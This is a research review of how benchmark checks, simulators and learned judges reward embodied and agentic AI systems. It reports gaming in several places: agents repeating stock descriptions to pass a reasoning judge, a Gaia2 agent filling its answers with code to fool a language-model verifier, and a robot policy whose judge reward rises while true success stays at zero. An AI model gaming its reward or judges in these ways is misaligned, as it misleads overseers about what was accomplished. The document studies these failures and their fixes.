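In EmboMatrix, language models write both the instruction and its success test. Some models play the members of a household, who discuss what they need from their robot until they settle on a request, such as bringing a chess set from the living room to the garden table for dad. Another model rewrites the request as goal predicates, such as the chess set being on top of the garden table. After the robot's last action, a program checks whether each predicate is true in the simulator.

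Lei and colleagues filter out duplicate and unsupported tasks, then load each scene to confirm that a robot can handle the objects. These steps show that a task is feasible, but not that the predicates mean the same as the instruction.

A success check also needs a numeric threshold for a word like "open". In a simulator where drawers slide continuously, someone has to decide how far a drawer must come out to count as open, and the instruction rarely includes that distance.

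### Conditions missing from the instruction

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr et al., 2026) gave coding agents a terminal on a simulated robot's computer and let them write their own control programs. The agents had the instruction and the sensor data but no access to the success predicate. With Claude Opus 5, they succeeded in 87.0% of episodes on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks with altered positions and goals, and in 39.4% on RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks.

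The researchers then compared 413 failed episodes with the predicates used to judge them. In 79 of them, the agent had done what it understood the instruction to mean and checked the result, but the predicate required something the instruction didn't mention. In another 19, the predicate contradicted the instruction. Together these make up about a quarter of the failures. On LIBERO-PRO they make up 59 of 104 failures, and counting all 59 as successes would raise the score there from 87.0% to 94.4%.

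In fourteen of the failures, the agent pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped short of a bottle in its path, but the predicate requires more than 140 mm. In seven others, the agent laid a bottle along a groove in a wine rack so that it wouldn't roll off, but the predicate requires the bottle's base to be in a 22 mm band at the foot of the rack. In another nine, the agent put the left moka pot on the stove as instructed, in one case within 1.2 mm of the burner's centre, but failed because the predicate checks the position of the other pot.

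An agent rewarded by the drawer predicate would learn to keep pulling, whatever happened to the bottle, while one rewarded by the moka-pot predicate would learn to move the right-hand pot when told to move the left one. Agents trained on demonstrations can learn to meet a hidden condition by imitation. In the demonstrations for the drawer task, for example, the drawer typically ends at 156 mm of its 160 mm travel.

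The figure of a quarter slightly favors the agent. In 17 of the 79 cases, the agent's final check was coarser than the predicate, as when it judged from depth measurements that a drawer was shut, and some people would call that the agent's mistake. Chu and colleagues classified the episodes by reading them, and only for one model. They read only failures, so they couldn't find episodes that had passed wrongly.

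### Checks that pass unfinished work

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for checks that pass unfinished tasks or fail finished ones. Their program has a language model describe what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code tests. The model then proposes states that would satisfy one description but not the other, builds them in the simulator and runs the unchanged checker. A second model decides whether the task is done by looking at pictures of the scene, without ever seeing the code.

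Across 142 tasks in three robot benchmarks, this search found 61 distinct faults in 49 tasks. Forty of the faults cause a check to accept unfinished work, and the other 21 cause it to reject finished work. Two people examined all 61 and agreed that each was a fault. The true number may be higher, since the model proposed at most four states per task.

| Cause | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The check omits a condition | 17 | A bottle lifted 3 cm counts as shaken |
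| The check reads an indirect signal | 16 | A computer mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above its stand, counts as placed |
| The check adds a condition | 15 | A digit 8 turned by half a turn counts as wrong |
| The region or threshold is too loose | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| The check passes too early | 3 | A stack of blocks counts as built while it is toppling |

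The mouse passes because the check reads the last command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. The benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, ends the episode at the first pass, which here comes one physics step after the command to open. Song and colleagues let ten such episodes continue with the gripper still commanded to open, and the object ended up in the right place in all ten. Early credit is therefore often harmless, but a robot that stopped at that point would get the same credit.

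They also repaired the checks and rescored existing robot policies. On RoboTwin 2.0, five policies lost between 2.7 and 3.9 percentage points. On RoboDojo, where the checks mostly reject finished work, six policies gained between 0.9 and 9.1 points. However, the RoboDojo test covered only 11 tasks already known to have a faulty check. The rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

On some tasks, the errors are much larger than the averages. In one task the robot has to press a bell, and the original check passes when the simulator registers a contact, which it can do across an air gap of up to 2 cm. With a repaired check, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, another lost all its successes, and a third lost none. Song and colleagues didn't train any agent on the faulty checks. If someone did, stopping just above the bell would earn the same reward as ringing it, and an agent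 that learned to stop there would be reward hacking.

Some tasks need no action. *Faster and Better?* (2026), a manual audit that found 22 benchmark bugs, describes a RoboCasa task about arranging drinkware in which the starting and destination counters are the same, so the task is complete before the robot moves. An agent could learn little from that reward except not to move the glasses.

### Errors in the physics

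A check can read the state correctly when the state itself is wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that put a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the robot failed the task. The cause was a rounding threshold in the physics engine. In such cases, the engine calculates an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the thin basket wall, even though they aren't touching, and pushes them apart in a single step.

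On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained a jump of this kind, as did 19 of its successes. In some of those successes, the can may have landed back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed all 59 episodes with the same actions but limited how fast the engine could separate the objects. In the replays, 21 of the failures became successes and 10 of the successes became failures. With the threshold itself corrected, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on these tasks, up from 89, and its results on 39 other tasks barely changed.

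If the uncorrected simulator were used as a training reward, it would penalize many good placements at random. An error that always favours the agent is worse, because the agent can learn to exploit it. On another benchmark, Zhou and colleagues saw objects stick to a gripper that was fully open. Their detection rule flagged 3.7% of 4,800 episodes. They watched 20 of the flagged clips, and in half of them the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. An agent trained on that benchmark might learn to carry plates without gripping them.

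### Side effects and unsafe routes

Goal predicates specify only what must be true at the end of an episode and leave everything else unconstrained. EmboBrain-7B's plan for the chicken wing ended with switching on the microwave and scored 1, so the goal evidently didn't include switching it off. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes this problem in long tasks, where an agent can satisfy the final predicate and still leave a person or an appliance in danger. It recommends checking safety throughout the episode and again at the end, including duties such as cleaning up.

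According to *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), the usual scores for agents that follow navigation instructions don't count collisions, so an agent can repeatedly bump into furniture on the way to its goal and still succeed. In a simulator where contact stops the agent, avoiding collisions also improves its success rate, but if the agent can slide along the wall, a success reward gives it much less reason to avoid them.

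*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in agents that use software tools. Eleven models attempted 201 tasks, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, the agent also did something the user hadn't authorised. The share was 4.1% on the 156 tasks that weren't deliberately ambiguous. These figures shouldn't be read as rates for household tasks, but household planning shows a related weakness. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), 74.1% of the tasks that endangered surrounding objects or the environment led to at least one unsafe plan, compared with 65.2% of those that endangered a person. The harm usually fell on something outside the goal, such as an item next to the one the robot was moving.

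One response is to add more conditions to the final check. BEHAVIOR-1K's usual score is the share of goal predicates that hold at the end, so a robot that meets three out of four gets 0.75 regardless of how it met them. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) adds safety conditions to this score, such as requiring kettles, mugs and bottles to end up within 30 degrees of their original orientation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests the whole trajectory against eight kinds of safety rule and scores safety separately from task success. Its thresholds are stand-ins chosen for the simulator, and meeting them doesn't certify that a real robot would be safe, so adding such a score to a training reward would add another proxy.

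### What EmboMatrix's shortcut hides

Extra predicates can help only if the simulator computes the events they cover. EmboMatrix omits many of these events because it places objects directly in a precomputed resting position, without moving an arm or checking for collisions along the way.

This shortcut accounts for most of the system's gain in speed. On its own, it reduces the average rollout time from 3.48 to 0.85 seconds. Loading scenes in advance lowers that to 0.14 seconds, and distributing work better among the simulators lowers it to 0.07. At that final speed, a million rollouts would need about 19 hours of simulation, compared with 40 days at the original speed.

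The drawback is that the checker can't detect anything that would have happened during the movement. If a glass stands between the robot and the microwave, a real arm might knock it over while putting the wing inside. In EmboMatrix the glass stays where it is, so the predicate "the glass is upright" is true whichever way the robot reaches, and adding it to the check changes nothing. An agent therefore can't learn from this reward to move the glass first.

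Besides being faster, the shortcut avoids contact errors during a placement. The engine computes no contact, so it can't throw the wing back out of the microwave, and an agent can't learn to exploit such errors. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a model that only chooses high-level steps, as long as nobody takes its success rate as evidence that the plans are safe to carry out.

### A script that solves ALFWorld

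All the faults so far lie in the check or in the simulator. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, November 2026) identifies a different problem in ALFWorld. The check correctly reports that the household task is done, but an agent has to notice very little to succeed.

They wrote a script called Patrol, which contains no language model. It counts how often each kind of object appears in each kind of place in the training games. Given a task, it visits the likeliest places in order, opens whatever is closed, and checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a fixed sequence of actions for that type of task. In one task, which was to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, it looked in cabinets 6, 5 and then 4, where it found the bowl, and finished in ten steps.

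Patrol solved all 134 games set in unseen rooms, in 9.7 steps on average. ALFWorld's hand-written expert, which has privileged access to the game's state, solves 90.3% of them. In rooms that appear in training, Patrol solved 138 of 140 games. In one of the two it failed, the ladle it needed was on a dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in Patrol's search order.

An agent doesn't even need to read the room description to learn where an object is. At every step, trained agents receive a list of the actions the game currently allows, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on that list only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A second version of Patrol, which read the list and ignored the room description, also solved all 134 games.

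Chen and Chen call this solving the game "open-loop", meaning without feedback, which slightly overstates it because the script does stop searching when it finds the object. But the script never needs to track the state of the room or check whether its actions worked. Many people had taken a high ALFWorld score as evidence that an agent was doing both.

### The LOOKOUT tests

Chen and Chen built a set of tests called LOOKOUT to find out what trained agents rely on. The first part is Patrol, because passing a test doesn't prove that an agent perceives the room if Patrol passes it too.

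The second part consists of 6,494 small edits to 1,376 situations taken from the expert's games. One edit adds the wanted object to a cabinet that didn't hold it. Another replaces the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens". Each edit changes the description, the action list or both, and should change what the agent does next. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities, before and after the edit, that the agent chooses one of the actions the edit should affect. The score is $q - p$ if the edit should make those actions more likely and $p - q$ if it should make them less likely. A score of 1 means the agent follows the edit completely, and a score of 0 means it ignores the edit.

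In the third part, agents play whole games under altered conditions. Chen and Chen empty every description of the room, add false "take" actions to the list at every stop, or both. In other games, each handling action has a 30% chance of having no effect, or the task comes with a hint that names the wrong place. The table shows the percentage of unseen games solved by an untrained model and four trained ones, including two trained with GiGPO, the method that compares actions taken from the same state.

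| Agent | Normal | Descriptions emptied | False actions in list | Both | Random failures | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| PPO, 1.5 billion | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 34.3 |
| GRPO, 1.5 billion | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| GiGPO, 7 billion | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.9 |

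The strongest agent, GiGPO-7B, still solves three quarters of the games without any description of the room. It doesn't depend only on the list, because it does even better when the list is misleading and the descriptions are intact. Its success rate drops sharply, to 23.9%, only when both are degraded. The small edits also suggest that it uses both. GiGPO-7B scores 0.50 for changes to the description and 0.25 for changes to the list, while the smaller GiGPO agent relies more on the list.

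Reports of failure had almost no effect on GiGPO-7B. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens" and edited the list of available actions to match, it scored 0.03. In the games with random failures, it repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still won 87.3% of those games because it detected the failure later, when the next action it needed wasn't on the list, but this added 7.4 steps per game. Patrol won only 33.6% under the same conditions, but adding a rule to repeat any action that gets "Nothing happens" brought it back to 100%.

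The agent responded far more to information given in the task. When given a false hint, GiGPO-7B went first to the place named in the hint in every game, and its success rate fell by 26.9 points.

Chen and Chen acknowledge several limits to these results. They ran each agent once per game, with the prompt it was trained on, and agents trained without an action list may behave differently. Misleading lists and random failures never occur in training, so an agent may do badly on them because they are unfamiliar, not because it can't interpret what it observes in the room. Patrol's success also depends on how similar ALFWorld's rooms are, so a less regular benchmark would be harder for it. They couldn't test the agents by removing the list, because every agent then scored zero. This was partly because agents no longer knew the exact names of things and wrote "coffee table 1" where the game requires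 "coffeetable 1".

### Reward hacking or a permitted shortcut

When an ALFWorld agent reads the action list and puts a clean bowl in a cabinet, it has done the task it is rewarded for. The designers put the list in its prompt, so reading it isn't tampering, and the agent isn't reward hacking in the sense used here.

This behavior is better described as shortcut learning. The list and the description of the room always agreed in training, so agents earned the same reward whichever one they used, and some came to rely heavily on the list. This is harmless where a reliable list exists, but a robot in a real kitchen won't have one.

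Agents ignore the failure reports because of the same gap in the training games. Object-handling actions don't fail at random in ordinary ALFWorld, so an agent gets no extra reward for checking whether they worked.

The ALFWorld shortcut could also reasonably be called reward hacking, a label Wang, Tian and colleagues apply to many shortcuts. If a designer used ALFWorld to teach agents to perceive a room, the reward would be a poor proxy, because an agent can earn all of it while hardly perceiving anything. But the label matters less than the fix. The checks for the bell and the moka pot need correcting, whereas ALFWorld's check is already right and its games would have to change, with lists that are sometimes misleading and actions that sometimes fail. Chen and Chen propose fine-tuning an agent on games like these, which would show whether today's agents can't use what they observe or have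 just never needed to.

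## Rewards given by learned judges

State checks can't decide every level of a layered reward. A simple program can't compare an agent's free-text description of a scene with the simulator's records, and when a physical robot puts a lid on a pot, the only record may be a video. In such cases designers often use a learned judge, a trained model that evaluates the text or video. Training then reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including behavior it accepts by mistake.

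### Outcomes, progress and reasoning

An outcome judge decides whether a finished attempt succeeded. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used one to train simulated and real robot arms. At the end of each episode, a vision-language model received the instruction and video frames of the attempt, and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Progress judges give partial credit. RoboReward, which Gumbsch and colleagues tested for comparison, rates a video from 1 to 5. Another, Generative Value Learning, estimates how complete the task is in each frame. It shuffles the frames first so that the model can't just give later frames higher scores. Other judges predict from a single action how likely the agent is to eventually succeed.

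A judge of reasoning reads what the agent wrote. In VAGEN, Wang and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the judge. The judge used about 23 million tokens during training on Sokoban alone.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a review of verifiers for robot policies, describes a trade-off between availability and credibility. People can assess task performance more directly, but having them judge every attempt is expensive. A learned judge is cheap to run, but the quality of its judgements depends on how well it generalises beyond its training data.

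*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong rewards, verifier error and specification error. Suppose a designer wants an agent to heat a chicken wing, and asks a judge whether the wing is in the microwave. If the judge answers yes while the wing is lying in front of the door, that is a verifier error, and a better judge would fix it. If the wing is inside but cold, the judge is right to answer yes, but the designer asked the wrong question, which is a specification error that a better judge can't fix.

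### How many passes are real

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen judges on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. The recordings came from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots, and three quarters of the failures had occurred naturally. Each judge received the instruction and the recording and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge passes and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

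Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and one rollout in ten truly succeeds. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 100 succeed and the judge passes 77 of them. The other 900 fail, and the judge passes 207 of those. Only 77 of the 284 passes, or 27%, are real. In general, if a share $p$ of rollouts succeed, and the judge passes a share $t$ of successes and $f$ of failures, the real share of its passes is

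$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

When one rollout in a hundred succeeds, only 3% of the rollouts that the same judge passes are real successes, compared with 77% when half succeed. A learned judge's passes are therefore least reliable early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds and the designer most needs a useful reward.

The assumption of equal accuracy on successes and failures matters because judges with the same balanced accuracy can divide their errors differently between the two. A judge that passes 90% of successes and rejects 64% of failures also scores 0.77, but when one attempt in ten succeeds, only 22% of the attempts it passes are successes. If it instead passes 64% of successes and rejects 90% of failures, that share is 42%.

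The lower figure may be closer to the truth. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of the second-best judge, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the judge's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. This was an informal reading of one model's errors, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

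Accuracy also depended on what the judge had to see. Judges did well when the outcome was obvious from which object had moved. On small-parts assembly, where success depends on contact, none scored above 0.60. If a judge were right 60% of the time on both successes and failures, and one attempt in ten succeeded, 14% of the attempts it passed would be real successes.

All five judges trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were made from, although two of the gaps were tiny. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. On 60 attempts from FailBench, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. An agent trained with it would rarely be rewarded, even for succeeding.

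Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may judge better. Developers would have to measure this on their own tasks, but few seem to. Li and colleagues found that current reports on agents that write programs for robots rarely state the judge's error rate.

### Why training enlarges the false share

Random errors would do limited damage. With the 77% judge, a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ earns an average reward of

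$$0.77\,p + 0.23\,(1-p) = 0.23 + 0.54\,p$$

More success still brings more reward. The errors add noise and slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best.

In practice, the judge's errors depend on what the robot does. Suppose the robot holds the object over the target and never lets go in 200 of the 900 failed rollouts, and the judge passes 95% of these but only 17 of the other 700. The total is still 207 false passes, so the judge's measured accuracy is unchanged. But holding the object earns 0.95 on average, while finishing the task earns 0.77.

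The next table assumes that each round of training makes a behaviour more or less common in proportion to how often it passes. This would happen if a developer kept only the rollouts that passed and trained the agent to imitate them perfectly.

| Rounds of training | Rollouts the judge passes | Rollouts that truly succeed | Passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 10% | 27% |
| 1 | 85% | 27% | 25% |
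| 2 | 90% | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 92% | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% | 5% |

The true success rate rises at first, because training removes the failures that the judge can recognise. It then falls as the agent learns to hold the object instead of finishing the task. The judge's pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady improvement. By the tenth round, the judge is correct on only 9% of rollouts, although it hasn't changed.

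PPO and GRPO change probabilities in a different way, but they also favour whatever earns more on average. If the judge had passed the held object less than 77% of the time, the agent would eventually have learned to finish the task. A judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the agent can find a kind of failure that the judge passes more often than success. A test on ordinary rollouts may contain few or no examples of that failure.

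### Rising reward without a single success

Gumbsch and colleagues observed an extreme case in a simulated task where a robot arm has to fit a nut onto a peg. They trained the arm using only the judgments of an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and recorded the results of the simulator's own success test for comparison. Over five training runs, the reward from the model rose while true success stayed at zero. The model often classified the attempt as successful while the arm was still picking up the nut.

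Their remedy was to rewrite the judge's instruction before training the robot. They took three demonstrations of each simulated task and cut each one into clips that all start at the beginning and stop at successive moments. Each clip had a label for whether the task was complete by then. A second vision-language model received a demonstration, the current instruction and examples of the judge's mistakes, and proposed a new wording. The program kept the new wording if it raised

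$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips passed}$$

and repeated this 100 times. The small weight makes avoiding false passes the priority. It also means that a search can get stuck on an instruction that makes the judge reject everything, so they ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

For a task in which the arm moves a can, the judge with the original instruction passed every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the tuned instruction, it passed 68.8% of finished clips and no unfinished ones. If one rollout in ten succeeded and these rates held during training, the share of passed clips that were finished would rise from 30% to 100%. It is reasonable to accept missing nearly a third of the successes, because with no false passes the average reward is $0.688\,p$, where $p$ is the success rate, and the agent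 can increase it only by succeeding more often.

Most of the tuned instructions state visible conditions, such as the mug being fully under the coffee machine. Some describe the scene wrongly. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the judge perceives it as red. An instruction fitted so closely to one model and camera may not work with others, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it could fail if visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

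The clips are also a narrow test because every unfinished clip is the early part of a demonstration, so few show the mistakes that a learning robot makes, such as dropping the can beside the bin. The training results are better evidence. Tuned instructions raised success rates by up to 40% on the simulated tasks. When a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot, it did about as well with the tuned judge as with a hand-written success test. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher with the tuned judge than with the untuned one.

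### Descriptions that fit almost any state

VAGEN's agents exploited a judge that scored their reasoning. The clearest examples come from FrozenLake, a puzzle in which the player must cross a frozen grid to reach a gift while avoiding holes. Early in training, the agents described the grid in varied ways, but later they repeated stock sentences such as "The player will be at the position of the gift", even when the gift was somewhere else.

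The judge's instructions partly explain why such a sentence could earn a reward. They tell the judge to mark a prediction correct automatically if the player has reached the gift. An agent that always predicts it will reach the gift will therefore be marked correct on the turn it does, without having looked at the holes. Similarly, in Sokoban, any prediction passes once the box is on the target. These are partly specification errors, since a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would still give the reward.

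Wang and colleagues give examples of this behaviour but don't report how often it occurs. They also found that agents' wording became more uniform during training whether or not descriptions earned a reward, so a repeated sentence isn't proof of reward hacking. They call their two-level advantage estimation a "double-edged sword" because it can also amplify a reward that is easy to exploit.

They developed two remedies. One has the language model only extract a list of facts from the agent's text, which a program scores against the true list. This F1 score combines precision, the share of the agent's statements that are correct, with recall, the share of the true facts that the agent stated:

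$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the true list has four entries, for the player, the gift and two holes. If an agent lists only the player, with the correct position, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4. A yes-or-no judge might have given the agent the full reward.

The other remedy is a penalty for repetition. The program tracks the sentences that the agent writes most often. In Sokoban, it subtracts 0.1 from the reward when a response matches one of these sentences and has an F1 score below 0.7, so the agent can repeat accurate responses without penalty.

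The penalty is small compared with the reward for descriptions, which has a weight of 0.5. If the matching score is the F1 score, an agent that writes a stock sentence scoring 0.6 earns 0.30 and loses 0.10, for a net reward of 0.20. It has a reason to improve, since an accurate description earns up to 0.50, but writing the stock sentence is still better than writing nothing. Wang and colleagues don't report how often agents exploited the judge before and after these changes.

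### Code-like messages in Gaia2

The same problem occurs outside robotics. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, contacts and other apps. An agent carries out requests by calling the apps' functions, and a verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference solution. Fixed values, such as which email the agent replied to, must match exactly. For free text, such as the content of a message, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the reference.

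Some tasks only require the agent to report information, such as which contact appears in the most calendar events. The agent can read without restriction, and the only action to check is its final message to the user. The reward therefore depends heavily on how the language model judging the agent interprets that message.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex code. In their example, which the judge passed, the agent wrote that it had counted the events for each contact, then added a long chain of nested conditions, like an unfinished template, and never named anyone.

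This was a verifier error, because the message plainly didn't match the reference answer. Froger and colleagues fixed it by also asking the judge about the style of the message, in wording that applies to every task. The added question stopped this exploit in later training runs and prevented further reward hacking. They could write such a check because they had seen what the agent did, and it might not catch an agent that misled the judge in fluent prose.

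### Learned process rewards on ALFWorld

A process reward model scores each action by how likely it is to lead to success. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trains one for ALFWorld's text games with a method called AgentPRM. Unlike the judges above, this model learns from the outcomes of the agent's own rollouts, as determined by a state check.

Each iteration has three steps. First, the agent plays about 10,000 games, including repeated attempts at the same task. For every action $a$ taken in a situation $s$, a program averages the discounted rewards that followed:

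$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)}\;\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}\,r_k$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of rollouts in which the agent took that action in that situation, $t$ is the turn when it did so, and $T$ is the number of turns. If the agent opens the microwave from the same situation in four rollouts and succeeds in three of them, the average is 0.75 before discounting. Second, the process reward model learns to predict these averages, including for actions it hasn't seen. Third, the agent trains to choose actions that the model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous policy, because the scores are based on that policy's rollouts and become less accurate as the agent changes.

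A 3-billion-parameter agent solved 64.9% of games in unseen rooms after supervised training. Three iterations of training with a process reward model raised this to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. Without further training, the final agent solved 91.0% when it proposed 16 responses at each turn and took the one that the reward model from the previous iteration scored highest.

Within each iteration, success rose and then levelled off. Choudhury attributes this to over-optimisation in situations unlike those the process reward model was trained on. In one run with a model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the process reward on validation data kept rising.

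Retraining the process reward model on the updated agent's rollouts reduced the problem and allowed further gains. If the agent has learned to prefer an action that scores well but doesn't help complete the task, the new rollouts contain that action followed by failure, and the next reward model learns to score it lower. The gains had nearly stopped by the third iteration, which Choudhury thinks is probably because a small model has limited capacity.

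Choudhury also trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, to test whether disagreement between their scores could reveal over-optimisation without measuring success. The scores all rose together, so they gave no warning. The models were trained on similar rollouts, so they may have made the same errors.

Retraining works here because ALFWorld can check whether each new rollout actually succeeded. If a robot's only success signal came from a vision-language model that judges video, that model would also label the new rollouts. A process reward model trained on those labels would learn to predict the judge's verdicts, including failures wrongly marked as successes.

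## Reward functions written by language models

People wrote the reward formulas described so far, although learned judges supplied some of the terms. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write the formula, as a short program that reads the simulator's state and returns a number. The model sets the levels, thresholds and weights, and can make the same mistakes as a human designer.

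### The design loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BIRD, breaks most of these methods into the same steps. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's interface, often its source code, and writes several candidate reward functions in Python. If the simulator has its own reward, the researchers withhold it. A program checks that each candidate runs, and reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each. The system then scores the policies, keeps the best candidate and sends the language model a report on it, often with statistics on how each term of the reward changed during training. The model revises the code and the cycle repeats.

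In one run, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and a policy was trained on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The model then received the training history of the best reward's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing the button, and rewrote the reward code.

The policy in this loop is usually a small neural network that turns measurements such as joint angles into motor commands. The language model designs the training but doesn't control the robot.

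*Eureka* (2023) established the loop. According to Li and colleagues, its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 environments. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) generated readable reward code that users could correct after watching videos of the robot. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, policies trained with this code did about as well as those trained with expert-written code, or better. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to Minecraft and added a language model that analyses failed attempts. Its agent obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts, up from 28.8% with imitation learning alone.

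### Training a language-model agent this way

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a multimodal language model with 0.5 billion parameters on rewards generated by another language model. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a user asks a household robot for "the cup" when there are several cups in the home. At each turn, the trained model chooses one of 116 skills or asks a yes-or-no question about the object's appearance, location or size.

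Llama-3 receives the full simulator state and the identity of the right cup. It lists the subgoals and the question sequences that would identify the cup, and a program rewards the agent for following them:

$$r_t = 10\,\mathbb{I}[\text{success}] + 2.5\,\mathbb{I}[\text{subgoal}] + u_t - 0.05\,\mathbb{I}[\text{question over budget}] - 0.01$$

The term $u_t$ rewards useful questions and adds up to at most 1 per episode. This total is divided by a question budget, normally the smallest number of questions that can provide the needed information, so if the task needs three questions, each earns about 0.33. People chose the formula and its weights, and Llama-3 only determines what counts as a subgoal or a useful question.

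| Training reward | Success in new scenes | Success on new, harder ambiguities | Questions asked per question needed, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and a small cost per step | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Subgoals written by a program | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |

In new scenes, the agent with programmed subgoals did about as well as a planner that picked a random object of the right kind and always delivered it. That planner succeeded 37.3% of the time. The agent asked many questions but apparently gained little from them. The question reward may not explain the whole 55-point gap, because Llama-3's subgoals also included searching for all the cups.

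The cap on $u_t$ stops the agent from collecting reward by asking useful questions forever. But a question over the budget lowers the reward by only 0.06, including the step penalty, so the agent makes up the loss if the question raises its chance of success by 0.6 percentage points. That may be why the best agent still asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed.

Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed only three question templates, so they could compute the answers and rewards before training. They expect generated rewards to be less accurate when agents can ask anything, and they don't know how accurate the rewards must be for training to work.

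### Comparing methods under equal budgets

Later systems mostly change how the search works. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and combines or mutates them. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges rewards in a tree and chooses which to revise using task scores and the language model's estimate of how likely each reward is to produce expert behaviour. CARD trains only one candidate per round, after checking that the candidate scores earlier successes above earlier failures. Gao and colleagues report that RF-Agent outperformed earlier methods on 17 control tasks, but studies in this field use different models, simulators and amounts of training.

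*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reran six methods with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. RF-Agent had five rounds instead of its original eleven, so a longer search might have favoured it.

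The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped: scoring candidates by task success, summarising the feedback, keeping four turns of history, and testing each policy at the point in training when it earned the most from its own reward.

With a budget of 16 candidate reward functions, having the language model revise them over several rounds helped on only three of ten robot-arm tasks, where writing all 16 at once did worst. On the other seven, revision made little difference.

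The rewards also didn't move closer to the simulator's own reward. The researchers measured the distance in a way that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on the arm tasks, it fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. A reward's closeness to the simulator's didn't predict how well its policy scored. Many different rewards can evidently train a high-scoring policy, which makes the score very important.

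### High scores for strange behaviour

To see what those scores meant, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method produced each one. They rated whether the robot did the task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. The clearest problem was in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

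The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the fault lies in the reference reward and not just in odd policies that reinforcement learning found.

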